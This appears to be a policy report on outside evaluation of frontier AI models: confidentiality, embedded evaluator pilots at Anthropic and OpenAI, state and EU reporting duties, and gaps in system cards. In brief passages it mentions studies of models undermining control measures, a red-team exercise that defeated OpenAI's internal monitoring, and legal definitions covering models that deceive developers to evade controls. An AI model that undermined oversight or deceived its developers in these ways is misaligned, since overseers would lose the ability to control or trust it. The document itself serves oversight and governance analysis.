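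Developers guard their models, and evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer learns the questions, it can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score will partly measure memorization. Some questions are also dangerous to reveal because they point to the most important steps in making a weapon. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in 2025 that outside evaluation of closed models needs "mutual privacy", meaning protection for both developers and evaluators.

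The usual arrangements protect either the developer's weights or the evaluator's questions, but not both. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, the weights stay safe, but every question passes through the developer's computers, and the evaluator has to trust the developer's promise not to record or use it. If the developer sent the weights to the evaluator instead, the questions would be safe, but the developer would have to trust the evaluator's security. Protecting the weights would be hard for a small nonprofit. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

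Charnock and colleagues point to two technical remedies. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a model can be run on a set of questions without either owner seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Neither is yet efficient enough for very large models, and enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

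Having evaluators work in the company's offices solves the developer's confidentiality problem, since nothing has to leave the building. But it makes confidentiality harder for the evaluators, who may struggle to keep test questions or early suspicions private when they work on the company's equipment.

### The arrangements in force

CAISI has agreements with five developers under which it can test models with reduced safeguards and do some of its testing in classified settings. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have also given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. Government testing can produce public results, as when CAISI's predecessor published its report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But nobody may publish classified findings until an official declassifies them, even if the developer would welcome publication.

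AI companies and private evaluators negotiated publication terms in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. A third person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

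**Anthropic.** On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

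Not everyone who evaluates Anthropic's models gets these terms. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators.

Even without a veto, a company can remove much of the evidence from a report. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and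 it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it meant. They had to take less on trust in the spring's *Frontier Risk Report*, because METR could state there that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

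OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the seven principles OpenAI issued for assessors in September already included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a way round a filter, because attackers could use it until engineers repair the filter, but it is harder to justify when the report finds that a company has monitored its models badly.

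The four evaluators have different jobs and terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will publish two reports. Under its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

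Transluce has a shorter and more restricted assignment, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations that was to begin in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Its team will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. The unredacted findings, including any about internal models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

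METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and will set its own priorities within that task. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. Charnock and colleagues had not seen an outside evaluator attempt this kind of white-box study on a closed model. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

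The four pilots give evaluators much more than a week with a finished model, but less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

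### Whether deep access costs independence

Evaluators who learn more from a company also depend on it more. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before Anthropic announced its terms. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre hosts some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many people in such a small field.

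Payment is the easiest of these ties to remove. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies supply access and tokens. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need fees from the companies it tests. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent, but assessing a company that might want to buy it still creates a potential conflict of interest.

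Confidentiality is harder to avoid. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about it. Evaluators have responded by negotiating for what Apollo calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This right makes it difficult for a company to hide that it has removed something important, but it doesn't give readers the evidence, and it works only if the evaluator is willing to complain.

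The risk of losing access could affect a report even if nothing is redacted. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a sentence or put off a question until the next evaluation, and outsiders would not notice. METR has published critical findings while depending on a developer's cooperation, for example in its October review of Anthropic's risk report. This is good evidence that METR will publish some unwelcome conclusions, but it cannot show whether METR has withheld others.

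METR avoided the problem when it evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, because anyone can download those models' weights. An evaluator of a closed model who lacks the developer's agreement has to wait for the release and then test the public version with its safeguards on. Supporters of deep access can therefore make the strong reply that an independent outsider would often be unable to answer the question. Transluce accepts both points, and says that embedded work cannot replace public research and other forms of oversight.

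Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to reduce evaluators' dependence on companies, so that a company could not choose an auditor for its leniency. They also want disclosure of financial ties, new ways of paying auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But Reuters reported that the companies were discussing two precautions against leaks. One would bar evaluators from being embedded at two laboratories at once, which would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. The other would have company employees watch the evaluators work, which could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

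### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. The company said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

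The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The accounts are partly compatible, because someone could break a confidentiality rule while discussing a genuine safety concern with an evaluator. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI had enforced them in the same way before. The affair did not end METR's work with OpenAI. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation,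 tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its models. They found several new weaknesses.

Evaluators still have reason to care whether the researchers' fear is justified. Von Arx told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Under OpenAI's November arrangements, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee who is not on the approved list cannot raise a concern about the company with Apollo in confidence.

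## Who receives the results, and under what duty

Contracts like Apollo's determine what one outside evaluator learns, while laws, other agreements and the developer's own choices determine who else learns of a result and how much of it they see. Take the invented company's biology trial, with its 22 successes against eight. Suppose the company earned more than $500 million last year, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model, and is about to sell it in Europe and the United States. Suppose also that new laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect in stages from January 2027, already apply in full.

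| Audience | What it receives | Detail | Timing | Legal duty? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's decision-makers | Write-up of the trial, with a recommendation | Everything | Before release | Partly, since the company must follow its published policy | Hold, limit or approve the release |
| Third-party evaluators | The model and some internal results | Depends on the contract | Usually shortly before release | No, except for the auditor Illinois requires | Check the method, advise, publish what the contract allows |
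| UK AISI and CAISI | The model, sometimes with filters off | Depends on the agreement | Often before release | No | Test the model, warn the company, brief officials |
| EU AI Office | Model Report | Full results, methods and samples | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Yes, for companies that rely on the EU code | Ask for more, examine the model, order a recall |
| State agencies | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Brief | Every three months; incidents within 15 days or 72 hours | Yes | Forward some reports to other officials |
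| Other developers | Warnings through an industry body | What the company chooses | Any time | No | Check their own models |
| Selected partners | Early use of the model, or a briefing | What the company chooses | Before general release | No | Repair their own defences |
| The public | System card | Summary, with redactions | By release | Yes | Compare companies, criticise, press for action |

### Inside the company and among its testers

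The write-up goes first to the managers who can hold the release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes who those managers might be. A signatory can meet its commitment by having a board committee oversee the risk, making the executives who run research or products responsible for managing it, and appointing another executive, who must not be in charge of developing or selling the models, to monitor them. In the invented company, someone who isn't responsible for the product would then check how the other executives handle the result.

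The outside evaluator receives whatever its contract provides. The EU code expects a signatory to use an independent evaluator or justify not having one. The signatory must also tell the AI Office what access and resources the evaluator had, or arrange for the evaluator to do so directly. Under that arrangement, an evaluator that had only four days with the model could report this to the regulator itself.

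UK AISI can warn a company about a weak filter and brief ministers, but it has no power to stop a release. CAISI also works through agreements with developers, within a federal framework that now includes Executive Order 14409.

### The confidential report in the European Union

Signing the code is optional. Companies can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to the same overview, the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. The European Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

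A signatory must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The AI Office gets the full report, except for redactions required by national security law. The invented company must therefore hand over the 22 and the eight, the trial design, the scoring, and how its staff got the best performance out of the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Random sampling prevents the company from choosing only reassuring conversations.

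The report must also compare the risk the model poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses at its most capable. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued for this while the code was still a draft. A regulator who saw only a model's refusals could not tell whether publishing the weights would be safe.

Besides the results, the European Commission's code requires the company to report its reasons for going ahead, including why it considers the risk acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what would make its justification fail. The invented company would probably have to write that its case depends on the filter. If testers later found a reliable way round the filter, the company would have to update the report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Signatories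 also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when they are about to release a more capable one.

The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It must provide the report by the day of release, but can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risks. The AI Office might therefore not read the results of the trial until three weeks after customers began to use the model.

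The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary if the model is at least as safe as an earlier model that meets the code's conditions. The summary need only describe the results at a high level. The invented company could probably comply by announcing that its model gave significant help with a biology task and that it had added a filter, without publishing either number.

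Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. The article still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. A national authority might therefore learn about the trial, but the public has no right to the full Model Report.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies to publish some information and file other information in confidence. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,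 public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

The same large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. They might cover the risk that a model escapes its developers' control while working on their research. The biology trial is mainly about what customers could do, so it would reach California through the transparency report, and the law does not require developers to give officials a fuller copy. In this case the AI Office in Brussels would know much more than the public, while the Office of Emergency Services might know only what is public.

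SB 53 requires a transparency report even when a company releases a model only to partners. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving the model to a bank to find flaws in the bank's software would probably trigger the report, but testing by METR would not.

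The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it was too vague. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that she signed amendments the following March to align the act with California's law. The two states' publication rules are now nearly the same, but New York gives its regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, more discretion. The office must approve any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, and it may consider adding further reporting or publication requirements. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they can operate a frontier model in the state.

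Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

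The auditor mainly judges whether the company has complied with the law's transparency requirements and its own policy. An auditor could look at the 22 and the eight, confirm that the model crossed the company's threshold, and check that the company held the release until the filter was ready. The auditor does not have to decide whether doubling was a sensible threshold. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the company may still redact it. SB 315 exempts any unredacted copy that the state holds from the state's freedom of information law, which suggests that officials may sometimes obtain one, but the auditor is the only outsider legally entitled to see everything relevant.

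The four regulators also differ in what they may pass on and what they may compel.

| Regulator | Deadline for incident reports | What it may pass on | What developers must provide | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Information to other authorities, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules | Model Report, further evidence and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
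| California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Incident reports and employees' reports, to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, to other government bodies | The same, an ownership statement, and anything new rules add | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
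| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | 72 hours | Incident reports, to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies | The same, an ownership statement and a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, the attorney general seeks these fines in court. The agencies' powers to forward reports matter because the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws, so a journalist cannot request them. Each state will eventually publish annual figures on incidents, but without naming companies. New York's office can send a worrying internal-use summary to another agency. Those summaries are not on the lists of reports that California and Illinois officials may forward.

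All three state laws use the same narrow definition of a reportable incident. It covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from catastrophic risks, which the laws define as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

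Reporting rules would be hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has reported an injury, so any duty to report the incident in California would probably depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much that raised the risk. The European Commission's code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, seems to fit better. But the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Act does not cover an internal evaluation.

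California's SB 53 protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents from punishment by the developer if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not extend that protection to reports made to outside evaluators, so a researcher who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on some other law.

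### Other developers, partners and a proposal from 2024

If the company's testers find a way round its biology filter, the method may work on other companies' filters. None of these laws requires the company to warn them. The main voluntary channel is the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A warning could shorten the others' exposure by weeks, but each company still decides what to tell its competitors, and the agreement does not cover developers outside the Forum.

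Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Because they could use the model itself, they could learn things about their own systems that no system card would contain. A hospital or small software firm that was not selected had no legal right to the same help.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a broader exchange. Governments would receive the most, including details of how companies trained their models. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but not commercially sensitive training details. A developer would have to contribute its own information to receive anyone else's. The proposal's biology examples include evidence of how much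 a model adds to existing non-AI methods, so the invented company would have had to show its rivals both figures, 22 and eight.

Kolt and colleagues expected companies to worry about trade secrets, their reputations, lawsuits, and rivals who might not take part. They suggested removing companies' names from some reports sent to competitors, and protecting companies from liability for what they reported. They recognised that a duty to disclose test results might discourage some companies from testing rigorously, since a company that does not look for a dangerous capability has nothing to report.

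President Biden's 2023 executive order called for developers to give the federal government the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold.

Some jurisdictions now legally require developers to report much of what Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to receive. The EU code covers detailed test results, safeguards and plans for future models, and the state laws cover incidents. The state laws also penalise materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Illinois has added independent auditors, who Kolt and colleagues suggested could help detect misreporting.

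The proposal's plans for sharing beyond government have made less progress. No law in the EU or these three states sets up a reciprocal exchange between developers or gives independent experts a regular supply of unpublished results. The proposal also included near misses, which the EU code partly addresses but the states' definition of an incident largely excludes. Companies have not gained the proposed broad protection from liability either. The EU code says only that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

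### What the duties miss

Companies have to publish reports only on models they release, so they can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to tell the public this. It did require the company to give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such a model internally, but Californians have no right to read that summary. In the EU, a company owes a Model Report only when it puts the model on the market. The AI Office may get some warning from the report on an earlier model, because signatories must outline how they intend to develop that earlier model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ.

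The laws exempt some developers entirely or almost entirely. In the three states, a company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. It does not have to publish the results of its risk assessments or submit summaries about internal use. A small laboratory with one very capable model could therefore withhold its biology results.

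A developer can also stay below the computing threshold. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation at all in the model card for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

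6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a thirtieth of the states' threshold and about a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Even if all these laws had been in force, the states would not have required the missing evaluation, and the EU would have required it only if the Commission had designated the model on other grounds. Compute is easy to count before anyone tests a model, but it is a poor guide to danger when a developer finds a way to reach the same ability with less compute.

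The state laws also cover companies that publish their models' weights, because they count making a model available for modification or copying as deployment. But these companies' main duties are due at release, and outsiders may discover important things about the model long afterwards. An independent group might download an open-weight model and find, as the evaluator with AL2 access did, that training it on virology papers sharply raises its score. None of these laws obliges the group to report this, so it can tell the developer, tell UK AISI, publish the result or do nothing. The states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a test result would not normally count as one if nobody was harmed.

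If the developer has signed the European Commission's code and learns of the group's finding, it may have to revise its Model Report, and the AI Office will then receive the new version. The developer could also add a filter to its own service, but not to copies people have already downloaded.

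## What public reports include, omit and withhold

For most people outside a developer, the system card is the main account of its dangerous-capability tests. The developer typically names the tests it ran for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, gives some scores, compares them with an earlier model's or with people's, and states whether the model has reached one of the developer's thresholds. To check that conclusion, a reader needs to know the test, the score, the comparison, the threshold and how the developer used them to reach it.

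### One claim taken apart

METR's June 2026 tests of whether Claude Mythos 5 could automate AI research are a useful example because METR was open about the tests' weak points. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported the result as a comparison. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it completed some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks.

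The 38 tasks do not establish that conclusion. METR acknowledged that it would have needed more hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's ability. METR relied partly on the kinds of mistakes it saw. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR also thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, and Anthropic gave it a little further evidence supporting this view. Readers can assess the mistakes and the trend, but they have to take the further evidence on trust.

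Three months later, METR's findings on the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, went into the system card itself. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, half the time that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR drafted the text, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final wording. Readers can tell that the evidence came mostly from the company because METR published a note on how the passage was written.

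### Biology in three cards from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares companies' reporting of chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers drew up in consultation with experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The paper covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria include the number of questions, the scoring method, how people did on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's mind.

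Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met by any. No report met the other seven. The reporting on each individual test met a smaller share. For one test in the o3 report, it fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and for another, eight of 22. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than five of 19. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three settled any disagreements. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so a low score means that information was missing, not that a company broke a rule.

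Some of the missing details would have changed how a reader understood the result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better than it should.)

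OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers asked the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology, but the single-answer version may have been too easy to show a difference between the models.

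None of the three reports included an example question from any test, fully described elicitation, or specified what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader could not tell whether the model had to plan a difficult procedure or just recall facts.

The study covers three reports from one spring and leaves out human-uplift trials, which are often more informative than question sets. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how much a card contains in late 2026, though they are still useful for knowing what to look for in one.

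### From a strong score to "safe"

A card could meet most of the STREAM criteria and still not explain why its results mean the model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) makes this complaint about the same three companies. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would cross its High threshold. On the four biology tests it reported, o3 scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model just below the threshold rather than above it.

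Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had led to its judgment. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. On hacking, it reported that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but it gave no figure. The earlier model had already passed two of the three.

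The companies may still have been right that expert-level scores were not dangerous. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave some evidence that a model can beat experts on written tests without helping a beginner much in the laboratory. But the companies did not have that result when they wrote their cards, and if they had other reasons for their view, readers needed to see them.

Stein-Perlman's second complaint was that companies often got weaker performance from their models than others could. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman wanted it to explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, and later recalculated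 it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he picked these examples because they were bad, so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

Stein-Perlman thought a company should find it easy to explain how it interprets its results and what would change its mind. The published replies are mostly indirect. A commenter on his post defended very high thresholds, arguing that the tests did not require models to remember things for long or learn as they went, as real projects do. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic of the company by listing what it had done for safety to its own disadvantage. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the list included its extensive reports and cards. Anthropic does publish a lot, but long reports don't necessarily give the reasons Stein-Perlman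 was asking for.

### The index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies and is more recent. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they chose. The three columns below are the most relevant here.

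| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials and outside testing. The information sharing grade includes whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, reports incidents, signs voluntary commitments and supports safety laws, so Anthropic's B+ is not a grade specifically for how it reports biology tests.

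The graders had only what companies had published and, for five of the nine, answers to a survey. A company that tested carefully and published nothing would look much like one that didn't test at all, so the F grades are good evidence that outsiders can't verify those companies' testing, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies. The index also suggests that Stein-Perlman's complaint applies to more recent models than the ones he wrote about, since the Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all make their thresholds more measurable.

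### Reasons to withhold

Public reports omit some information through carelessness and some deliberately. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is the standard classification of the ways true information can do harm, and several of its categories apply to the invented company's biology trial.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details that someone could use, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen. The trial's transcripts might contain such details, since they record working advice on a sensitive laboratory skill. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. If the company published that its model was most useful for one particular step, a group might learn which part of its plan no longer needed an expert. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already available. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has many possible methods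 to choose from, and that knowing which of them experts fear shortens the search.

A report can leave out the transcripts and the name of the step without affecting the numbers. Only the attention hazard clearly applies to the score, because someone who reads that a model raised success from 20% to 55% learns that the model is worth trying. They gain little from this if the model is available only behind a filter that works, but if anyone can download its weights, they can have a usable tool in an afternoon.

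Companies also give away much of this information in other ways. Amodei wrote in the same October reply that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards because it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". After that, anyone looking for a capable model had reason to look at Anthropic's. The exact figures would add little for that person but would greatly help a scientist judge whether the safeguards were proportionate. A company that published only reassuring scores would also give information away, because people would soon learn to assume that any score it withheld was high.

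The second reason for secrecy is that test questions can leak into training data. Suppose a model can answer half of a set of 100 questions. If 20 of them leak and the next version memorises the answers, its expected score rises to

20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60,

although it has learned nothing else about the subject. This is a strong reason to keep most questions private, but it doesn't apply to the score, the number of questions or the way the company marked the answers. It applies only weakly to a single example. In Anthropic's set of 33, one leaked question could raise a later score by at most three percentage points, and Anthropic could avoid even that by dropping the question from the test. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, removed.

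Security is the best reason for withholding information about safeguards, but it no longer applies once engineers have fixed the flaw. Until then, even the score may be worth withholding, since a figure of 45 successes in 100 would encourage attackers to look for a method they know exists. Security also justifies withholding less than companies might like, because a company can report that a monitoring system missed many incidents without revealing which ones it would miss in future.

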